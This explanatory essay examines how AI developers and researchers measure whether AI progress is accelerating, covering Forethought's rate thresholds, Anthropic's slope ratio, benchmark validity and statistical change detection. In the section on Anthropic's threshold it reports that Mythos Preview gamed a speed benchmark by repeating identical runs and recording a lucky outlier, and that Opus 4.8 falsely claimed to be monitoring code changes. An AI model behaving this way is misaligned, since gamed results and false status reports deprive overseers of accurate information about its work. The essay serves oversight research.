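$$x = \frac{18}{k-1}$$

A doubling of the pace triggers the warning after 18 months, and a jump straight to triple speed triggers it after nine. In those nine months the company makes 27 months' worth of progress at a speed that Forethought considers dangerous. The six-month version of the rule would cut the delay to three months, but only if the company already believed that AI was responsible.

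Forethought's backup is to test whether a model can do a set of AI research tasks, for example ten, by itself. A company could argue that a model that fails more than half of them won't speed up research much. If a model passes and the company still doubts that it could speed up research much, Forethought suggests a pause while a few employees try the model in a randomised trial that compares their work with and without it. The proposal therefore relies on a capability threshold in the case where the rate threshold is weakest.

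### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a rate threshold, which the company quotes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a system card is the report it publishes with each model). Anthropic says it will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, gives a doubling of the pace as an example of such acceleration.

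Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme. The threshold therefore counts only AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that the use of AI causes. A threshold on total pace would also trigger when a company sped up by hiring people or buying chips. Anthropic expects that its researchers' output would have to far more than double for progress to double, because each additional unit of research effort tends to yield less than the last.

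Forethought's threshold excludes gains from extra computing power, whereas Anthropic's starts with the overall ability of its models, which extra computing power also improves. Forethought would have the company pause after an unexplained acceleration until it knew the cause, but Anthropic investigated the jump at Mythos Preview while its staff kept using the model every day.

### Calculating the slope ratio

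Anthropic measures its pace with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The April version drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

To look for a change of pace, the company takes its own models and keeps the best score that each achieved at any setting. It drops every model that did not raise the previous record. It then plots the remaining scores against time, chooses a breakpoint and fits one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is

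$$\frac{\text{index points per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{index points per year before the breakpoint}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. Because the result depends on the breakpoint, Anthropic repeats the calculation using one breakpoint for each of the three models before the latest release.

Anthropic also checks how much the result depends on its data. It refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and uses the spread of the results as error bars. It has also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and recalculated the index as of each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first appears. Anthropic says the size of the upward bend at Mythos Preview varied significantly with the data and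 method. It is least certain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

The breakpoints move forward with each release, so if progress stayed at double speed for several years, the fast years would gradually enter the earlier segment and the ratio would drift back towards 1. Forethought avoids this by always comparing with 2020–23.

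### The readings for 2026

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher ratio depends on little more than two models that Anthropic announced two months apart, so release timing strongly affects it. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year, and a new one scores 6 points more than the last. If the new model comes out two months after the last one, the recent pace is 36 points a year, or 2.4 times the old pace. If the company holds the same model back for two more months, the ratio is 1.2.

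Anthropic has since placed each new model against the line through its models before Mythos Preview:

| Model | System card | Position relative to the old line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 5.8 points above | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 1 point above, within the error | Unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | On the line | Unchanged |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Above, about as far as the Mythos models | Unchanged |
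| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Above, about as far as other recent Mythos models | No further change |

The old line rises by 13.6 points a year, so at 5.8 points above it, Mythos Preview arrived about five months early. That is a long way from Forethought's warning, which would require a company to get 18 months ahead of its old trend within 18 months. (The comparison is loose, because Forethought counts only software progress and uses an older baseline.)

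"Unchanged" in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's rule excludes them from the calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a score of 162.1 points, nominally the highest the company had measured, against 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. But Anthropic regarded the two as statistically indistinguishable and left Opus 5 out as a non-frontier model. Including it would probably not have raised the ratio, since a gain of 0.8 points is only about three weeks of progress at the old pace. However, excluding models that don't set a record also excludes the months in which no model beat the record, and those months are evidence that the pace has fallen back.

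By September, Anthropic had settled on an interpretation of the jump at Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes the jump as a one-time event and the progress since then as continuing at about the old pace from a higher starting point.

A jump of this kind can look like an acceleration for a while. Suppose progress is steady at 14 points a year, apart from a single leap of 6 points. Two months after the last model before the leap, the total gain is 8.3 points, which is a pace of 50 points a year, or 3.6 times the steady pace. After a full year, the gain is 20 points, or 1.4 times the steady pace. The underlying pace never changed, but people preparing for more capable models permanently lost about five months.

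The scores are too imprecise to prove the September interpretation. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a range of 158.20 to 169.00, which is as wide as more than nine months of progress at the old pace. The company also recalculates the whole index each time it adds models. Between July and September, this lowered Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.46, a change equal to about seven weeks of progress. In July, Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and said it would keep comparing later models' scores with the trend.

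### Why Anthropic thinks it has not crossed the threshold

Anthropic accepted in April that its progress had sped up at Mythos Preview, but it concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is also the evidence outsiders are least able to check, because Anthropic kept the details secret to avoid revealing its research, although it told external reviewers more.

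The other evidence concerned Mythos Preview's usefulness. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic concedes that it mostly checked claims of success, which could bias this result.

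To judge whether a model could replace its researchers, the other half of the threshold, the company relies mainly on its experience of using each model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgement on Mythos Preview after talking to employees and observing their work. In one failure that Anthropic published, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments while trying to speed up a program, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky timing, and then recorded an outlier as a new best result. Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when nothing was monitoring them.

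Examples like these make it hard to believe that the models could replace a research team. They are weaker evidence about speed, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model might dramatically accelerate research despite major weaknesses. Its staff surveys have also been small. One of 18 people surveyed about Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's earlier decision on Opus 4.6 rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model.

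The later system cards add other measurements. In July, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work, mostly by carrying out engineering tasks and less by exercising research judgement, but had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace. Its staff had also not adopted Opus 5 as it would expect if the model were a large practical advance. In September it described CoBench, an internal test in which a model receives Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

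METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. In findings that Anthropic published, METR judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that the staff who reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview had overestimated it. One result pointed the other way. On a contest to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's previous models, consistent with above-trend growth in some skills that AI research needs. (METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks.)

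Anthropic has not changed its conclusion, but in April it was less confident in it than it had been for any earlier model, and in August it reported "early signs of potential acceleration". Outsiders can estimate a slope ratio from public benchmark scores, but the decision depends on what caused the slope to change, and Anthropic withholds many of its measures of the cause as commercially sensitive.

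### When a steady pace hides a speed-up

In the April system card, Anthropic says that if overall progress has not accelerated, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating it. This would let the company stop investigating whenever the slope ratio stays near 1. The inference works only if nothing else is slowing progress.

Let *R* be the slope ratio, *A* the factor by which AI multiplies the pace, and *B* the factor by which the pace would have changed without AI. Then

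$$R = A \times B$$

If the company's other sources of progress weaken so much that its pace would have halved without AI, *B* is 0.5. AI could then double that pace, and the slope ratio would still be 1.

A smaller slowdown is plausible. If training runs stop getting longer, for instance, training compute could grow about a fifth more slowly on a log scale. If the rest of progress slowed in proportion, *B* would be 0.8, and a doubling caused by AI would appear as a ratio of 1.6. Progress can also slow because research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas.

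Anthropic's own account suggests that *B* may already be below 1. In September, the company called internal use of recent models a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. If the rate would have fallen without those models, then AI is speeding up progress in a way that isn't visible in the total rate.

A steady pace leaves as much time to prepare as before, whatever is producing the progress, but only while the slowdown lasts. If a shortage of chips is hiding the effect of AI, progress could jump when new data centres open, and the company would not have the safeguards that the threshold was meant to trigger. Tracking growth in computing power and research staff alongside the index would partly remedy this. Anthropic has both figures, so it could at least tell when a ratio near 1 was not reassuring.

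### A model's effect shows up only in its successors

Anthropic's remaining argument in April was that the slope ratio measures past progress. The rise up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. Mythos Preview could affect the slope only by helping to build later models.

This describes the measurement correctly, and it means that evidence about a model arrives late. Anthropic's staff first had wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company published its assessment six weeks later. Opus 4.7 came nine days after that and fell close to the old trend line, but most of the work on it was probably finished before Mythos Preview could contribute much. The models from the summer are better evidence, and if Anthropic is right that they returned to the old pace, Mythos Preview did not double it.

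Waiting for this evidence would lose valuable time if a model really did start a takeoff. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of progress on the day researchers begin to use it, and the first model it helped build comes out six months later. The company will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year before its index can show any change. Internal measures also lag, and Anthropic says it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

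However, the argument is a weak reason to think that the company has not crossed its threshold. The threshold is met if AI is dramatically accelerating progress, whichever model is responsible. If AI had caused the rise before Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold earlier, with models it had already cleared. The April conclusion therefore depends on the claim that human researchers made the advances, which outsiders can't verify.

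A company that wants an earlier answer has to estimate, before a model's successors exist, what the model will do for research. Forethought's randomised trial and CoBench are two ways to do this. Both measure what a model can do, so the company still has to work out how much that would speed up research.

### Speed limits

A rate threshold triggers an investigation or more safeguards, but it doesn't cap the speed of progress. Forethought also proposes a speed limit, as one of the protections a company should have before it continues past the early warning. The company would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI under its current procedures, then commit to going no faster.

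The safe speed would depend on how long the procedures take. Suppose testing a model and getting outside approval take three months, and the results stay valid for six months' worth of progress at today's pace. The company could then move at most twice as fast as today, because any faster and each approval would be out of date before the next one was ready. It could raise the limit by testing faster. Forethought adds that staff need time to discover risks nobody thought to test for, and that whistleblowers need time to come forward if the company breaks its own rules. A known limit might also reassure rivals that they don't have to rush.

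A company could get around the limit by adopting a new policy with a higher one, or by using an exception that lets it exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a competitor that is "demonstrably less cautious". The exception is understandable, since a limit that only careful companies obey would let careless ones take the lead. But most companies think they are more careful than their rivals, and in a close race nearly all of them could claim the exception. The limit's effectiveness would depend largely on another of Forethought's protections, an independent organisation that has to approve any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly.

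## The case against the curves: do they measure real capability?

Rate thresholds and speed limits only work if someone can measure how fast AI is improving. Critics of the published trends doubt that anyone can, including some who don't dispute the test scores.

### Equal steps on the scale

Saying that the pace of progress has doubled means comparing two distances on a scale, such as the points gained this year and last year. The comparison makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10° to 20° is the same rise as from 20° to 30°. Places in a race form only an ordinal scale, because they show who beat whom but not by how much.

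Test scores put AI models in order fairly well, but it is much less clear that they measure the distances between them. Take an invented capability index with one new model a year:

| Year | Index score | Gain | Rescaled score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 140 | 20 | 130 | 10 |
| 4 | 160 | 20 | 140 | 10 |

On the original scale, the pace doubles after year 2, so the slope ratio is 2. The rescaled version counts every point above 120 as half a point, which turns the bend into a straight line with a slope ratio of 1. Rescaling might be justified if, for example, the newer tests separate strong models more sharply than the old tests separated weak ones, so that the same improvement earns more points. Both versions rank the models identically, so we can't tell from the ranking which scale is right.

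The distances between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on Epoch AI's assumption that the curve linking capability to score has the same S-shape for every benchmark, differing only in position and steepness. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances.

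The time horizon has a real unit, but equal increases in time may not be equal gains in capability. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (4 hours 53 minutes on METR's corrected figures) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) is larger than all the progress before it. Few people would accept that as a measure of capability, so researchers use a logarithmic scale, on which the same step is 1.3 doublings and the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 is 13. This assumes that every doubling is an equal gain, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, which suggests otherwise. Kwa and colleagues also built their suite from two larger collections and 66 shorter tasks. If the long tasks separate models more sharply than the short ones, steady progress will seem to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

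The index and the horizon both appear to rise faster from about 2024. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they use the same kind of curve and similar kinds of test. One of the measures Epoch AI used as a cross-check showed no acceleration.

This objection weakens the case for rate thresholds far more than the case for capability thresholds. If a company sets a capability threshold at the ability of the year 3 model, a model crosses it in year 3 on either scale. But a company that had promised to act when the rate of progress doubled would act on one scale and not the other.

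### Tasks that a computer can mark

A sound scale could still measure the wrong skills. In reinforcement learning, the easiest way to recognise a successful attempt is to have a program check the answer, and testers like automatic marking for the same reason. In its January post on the limits of its method, METR points out that developers can train their models on any task a computer can grade. To avoid overstating real ability at all, testers would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the AI companies' own, which is hard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, likewise expects current techniques to work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where software can verify the results.

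A company could also target the test more directly. Most of METR's longer tasks came from one collection, and *How to game the METR plot* observes that anyone can read descriptions of the tasks in it. Only about 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, and most tasks of that length were hacking contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could generate similar exercises, or buy them from a contractor, and train on them. METR has a check that leaves out the tasks anyone can read online, but it can't detect training on exercises that merely resemble the tests.

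Automatic marking also excludes work whose quality is a matter of opinion. Witkin notes that METR itself lists automatic scoring among the systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* argues that the most important question about any month-long task is whether its result can be reliably checked automatically. If it can, the reviewer expects models to succeed half the time within five years. In ordinary software work, people often can't be certain what a correct result would be.

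METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right interpretation, because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. Lee adds that people's goals may change while they work, and that they may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. METR added more open-ended tasks in November, but the horizon is still hardest to interpret at the lengths that matter most in forecasts of a takeoff.

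A horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can hand every shorter task to the model. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, but its whole suite held about 230 in March 2026. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, each remaining failure will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

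### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* pointed out that people were still writing their own emails when the best models had horizons of about an hour, even though most emails take less time than that to write. Epoch AI attributed this partly to people underusing the models, but thought there were more basic reasons. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. METR also cites OpenAI's finding that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, there was no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR can't explain this result, which is puzzling because the price should be a decent guide to how long the job takes.

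The strongest evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared these records with benchmark trends at 80% success. He calculated that AI systems reach that rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures of the agents' tools.

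Naam estimated benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, counting about five index points as one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours. The original *AI 2027* forecast, a fast-takeoff scenario, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

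OpenAI has published success rates that allow a rough check. The table below takes the middle of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits the same kind of curve that METR uses:

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
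| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. Still, they support Naam on the size of the internal horizon and its slow growth. At 50% success, however, the internal horizon's doubling time is not far from METR's latest 3.6 months. If the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months at both success rates, the gap between the benchmark and internal horizons would have widened about threefold at 80% between March and October, but only about 1.5 times at 50%. Naam's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his choice of success rate.

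Part of the gap may also come from timing different people. In November, METR reported a horizon of about a working week at 50% success, about 18 times as long as the internal horizon calculated for October. But METR times people who are new to a project, and on one set of repairs such people took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, this could explain most of the gap at 50%. Naam allows for a tenfold difference of this kind, which leaves a three- to fourfold gap at 80%.

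OpenAI's records have their own biases. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and that the results excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Those cases probably include much of the messy work that critics care about. OpenAI also cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

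An agent's average success rate depends on which tasks researchers give it, because success varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If researchers gave them three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the average would be about 66%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 39%, even though the agents were no better or worse. Researchers will push the average up as they learn which tasks agents do well, and pull it down if they respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

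Google's data can't show whether the gap is growing because, according to Naam, its chart covers only one period. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its newest model, also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that agents wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. Counting the code written would give a very different impression of how much work the agents could do alone.

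Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* cites unnamed people who said that Gemini 4 performed worse when employees used it than it did on benchmarks. Google disputes this, and another employee denied that the model struggles with messy coding.

AI systems can be very useful even if their horizon at 80% success is short. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher can check an agent's work and try again, so an agent that often fails may still save time.

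### Is the bias stable?

People who track trends can accept much of this criticism and still use the slope. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI systems will reach a given level in real work about 18 months after they reach it on benchmarks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which is consistent with a stable bias.

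A constant bias is worse for fixed thresholds than for trends, because it would make a model appear to cross the line 18 months early. Thresholds often rely on the same kinds of test as the trends. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google said it could not rule out that the model was approaching several of its thresholds. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi says AI companies generally run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgement. Rejecting the trends as unrealistic therefore gives no reason to trust the thresholds, unless the tests behind them are better. They can be better, because a developer checking one threshold can run a realistic trial that would be too expensive to repeat for every model over many years.

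If the bias in task lengths changes over time, the slope of the trend is wrong too. A moderate change matters little over the long run. METR's tasks span about a 10,000-fold range in length, or 13 doublings, so an error of one doubling changes the slope by about 8%. Over a short period, the same error can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months. If the "eight-hour" tasks really take people four hours, the horizon doubled only every six months. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because METR had no human timings for most of its longer tasks. Timing more people on those tasks would show whether METR had overestimated their length.

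Testers could look for the effects of training by giving each new model both published tasks and tasks that no developer has seen. If the gap in success rates between the two sets kept growing from one model to the next, results on the published tasks would be overstating the pace of progress.

To test models on real work, a company could save a fixed set of past requests, run every new model on them and have people grade the results. Because the mix of tasks would stay the same, a steadily growing gap between these results and the benchmark horizon would show that the bias was getting worse.

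OpenAI's existing figures give some reason to suspect this. Its internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule, the 80% horizon should therefore have doubled 1.9 times between March and October, but the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives 0.4 doublings. A fixed set of requests would show how much of that shortfall comes from researchers giving the agents different work.

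## Can a change of pace be detected from a few releases?

Even if benchmarks measured real ability perfectly, it would be hard to tell when the pace of progress had changed, because so few models set new records. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record on its capability index between September 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between them averaged 53 days and ranged from 16 to 104. On average, each model beat the previous record by 2.2 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the last of them, Claude Fable 5, extends about 3 points either side of its score, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. The average gain is therefore about as large as the standard error.

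Time horizons have the same problem. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. The error bars on its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models' results are correlated.

When a new model scores well above the old trend line, progress may have sped up for good, developers may have made a one-off leap after which the old pace will resume, or the model may have been lucky in the tests. One score isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone preparing safeguards. A lasting speedup shortens all the time they have left, a one-off leap takes away a few months once, and a lucky score doesn't change how long they have.

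### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough search for a bend so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another that it built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers that the computer chooses to match the data:

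| Curve | Formula | What it means for the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Reasoning models can start from a different level and have a different pace |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one bend | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
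| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with *p* above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit past data better, even if the extra bends only follow the noise. The researchers therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. They fitted every curve to only the earliest results and measured how far each one missed the later scores. They then repeated the process, adding one result at a time, until they ran out of data. The first forecasts started from January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the capability index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

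Before comparing the curves, they chose the average error over the following six months as their main measure. They also checked the error for the next release alone and over three, nine and twelve months. They prepared each dataset in four ways to see whether the choice of models mattered. One version filled in the days between records with a sloping line, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

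Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best forecasts for those three came from separating reasoning models from other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast.

The exception was WeirdML, where a straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration is narrower than the other measures indicate. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to detect an acceleration even if there was one. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they can't show how general the acceleration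 is.

The study did not establish a law of growth, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split on individual measures. To decide which curves were close to the best, the researchers removed one result (or one block of days) at a time and checked whether a different curve came out ahead. They call this an approximate method, not a formal statistical test.

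*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis, found that four different shapes fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line, the horizon will reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. If it follows a quadratic, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. The existing data can show that progress is faster than in 2023, but not whether it is still speeding up.

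### The break that followed reasoning models

The clearest trend break on record followed a change in training methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for Epoch AI's series of non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored only one point higher than o1-mini, which was more than five months older.

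In the same few months that reasoning changed, developers also did more reinforcement learning after the initial training and used more computing power for each answer. These changes overlap so much that researchers can't separate their effects using trend data.

It is also hard to tell from the data when the break happened. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, whereas METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls the earlier date ironic because people were saying at the time that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was reaching its limits.

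The early date may be a product of the method. A bent line has no way to represent a sudden jump, so if the scores jump and then rise more steeply, the computer can fit them best by starting the steeper line earlier. If the jump is *J* points, the two lines meet before the jump by

$$\frac{J}{\text{new pace} - \text{old pace}}$$

When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored about 4 points more than the best non-reasoning model that month. At 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, the two trend lines meet half a year earlier, in March 2024. A bend in the overall trend that spring would therefore be consistent with a cause in September.

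Researchers were slow to identify the break. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of a faster trend in March 2025. Later that year, Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to the real scores and found that the pace had risen 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale. This was the largest acceleration in the data, but it fell just short of the twofold rise needed to trigger their alarm. When they included sparser results from before 2023, the rise was only about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's comparison of the eight curves appeared 19 months after the first reasoning models.

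### How long a simple alarm takes

Some of that delay is unavoidable, and a simplified example shows roughly how much. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, a leading model is released every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The alarm sounds when two releases in a row score more than 4 points above the old trend.

If the pace doubles, the first release after the change is 2.3 points above the old line, the second 4.7 and the third 7.0. The second and third both exceed 4 points, so the alarm sounds after six months. If the pace rises only 1.3-fold, each release adds 0.7 points to the gap. The sixth release is the first to exceed 4 points, at 4.2, and the alarm sounds at the seventh, after 14 months.

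Measurement errors can make the alarm sound earlier or later. If the errors are normally distributed, the alarm has a 60% chance of detecting the doubling within six months and a 94% chance within eight. For the smaller speed-up, the chance is 15% within ten months and 51% within 14.

These figures are optimistic because the example treats the old pace as known exactly. In practice it has to be estimated, and an estimate from five releases at two-month intervals has a standard error of 3.8 points a year, almost as large as the 4.2 points a year that the smaller speed-up adds. The example also assumes evenly spaced releases with independent errors. Releases can share an error, for instance if a newly added benchmark happens to suit all the latest models. If the pace has not changed, the chance that two particular releases in a row are both more than 4 points too high is about 1 in 1,900 with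 independent errors, but about 1 in 44 if they share the same error.

Trends that include only record-setting models also tend to overstate ability, because among several models of similar ability, the one with the luckiest result is the most likely to set the record.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test of the alarm on the 2024 break. A line fitted through the five record-setters from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rises by only 2.3 points a year. In September 2024, o1-mini was 7.4 points above that line, and in December o1 was almost 13 points above it. The alarm would have sounded in December, three months after the first reasoning models came out.

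However, Epoch AI's longer series, which goes back to 2021, puts the old pace at about 8 points a year, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. With a line of that slope through the average of the same five models, o1-mini falls just short of the 4-point mark, and the alarm goes off only after o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025. The timing of the alarm therefore depends as much on the estimate of the old pace as on the new scores.

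Nobody could have run this test in 2024, because Ho and colleagues only published their method in 2025 and some of the benchmarks behind today's scores did not exist yet. But the result suggests that most of the delay came from the lack of a suitable index rather than too few releases.

### Fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Factories faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. An inspector who measures parts from a machine wants to know quickly when it has drifted out of adjustment, without stopping production for every odd measurement. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method now called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of how far the measurements exceed what the inspector expects:

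$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - k)$$

Here $x_n$ is the number of points by which release *n* exceeds the old line, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary error. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of low scores can't offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen level.

With an allowance of 2 points and an alarm level of 6, the excesses of 2.3, 4.7 and 7.0 points after a doubling of pace bring the running total to 0.3, 3.0 and 8.0, so the alarm sounds at the third release. CUSUM also uses the size of each excess. Scores of 3.9, 9 and 3.9 points above the line would not trigger the two-in-a-row rule, because only one of them exceeds 4, but the running total would reach 8.9 at the second score and sound the alarm.

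Lowering the alarm level brings earlier warnings and more false ones. The table gives the detection times in the same example, leaving out measurement error after the change, with a standard approximation for the time between false alarms:

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Time to catch a doubling | Time to catch a 1.3-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 350 years | 6 months | 14 months |
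| 4 points | 46 years | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 points | 6 years | 4 months | 10 months |

Each cut of 2 points makes false alarms seven or eight times as frequent and speeds up detection by at most two months. This fits the general pattern in change-point theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems, where the delay rises only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A monitor can therefore avoid most false alarms with a modest increase in delay, but tolerating more of them won't make detection much faster.

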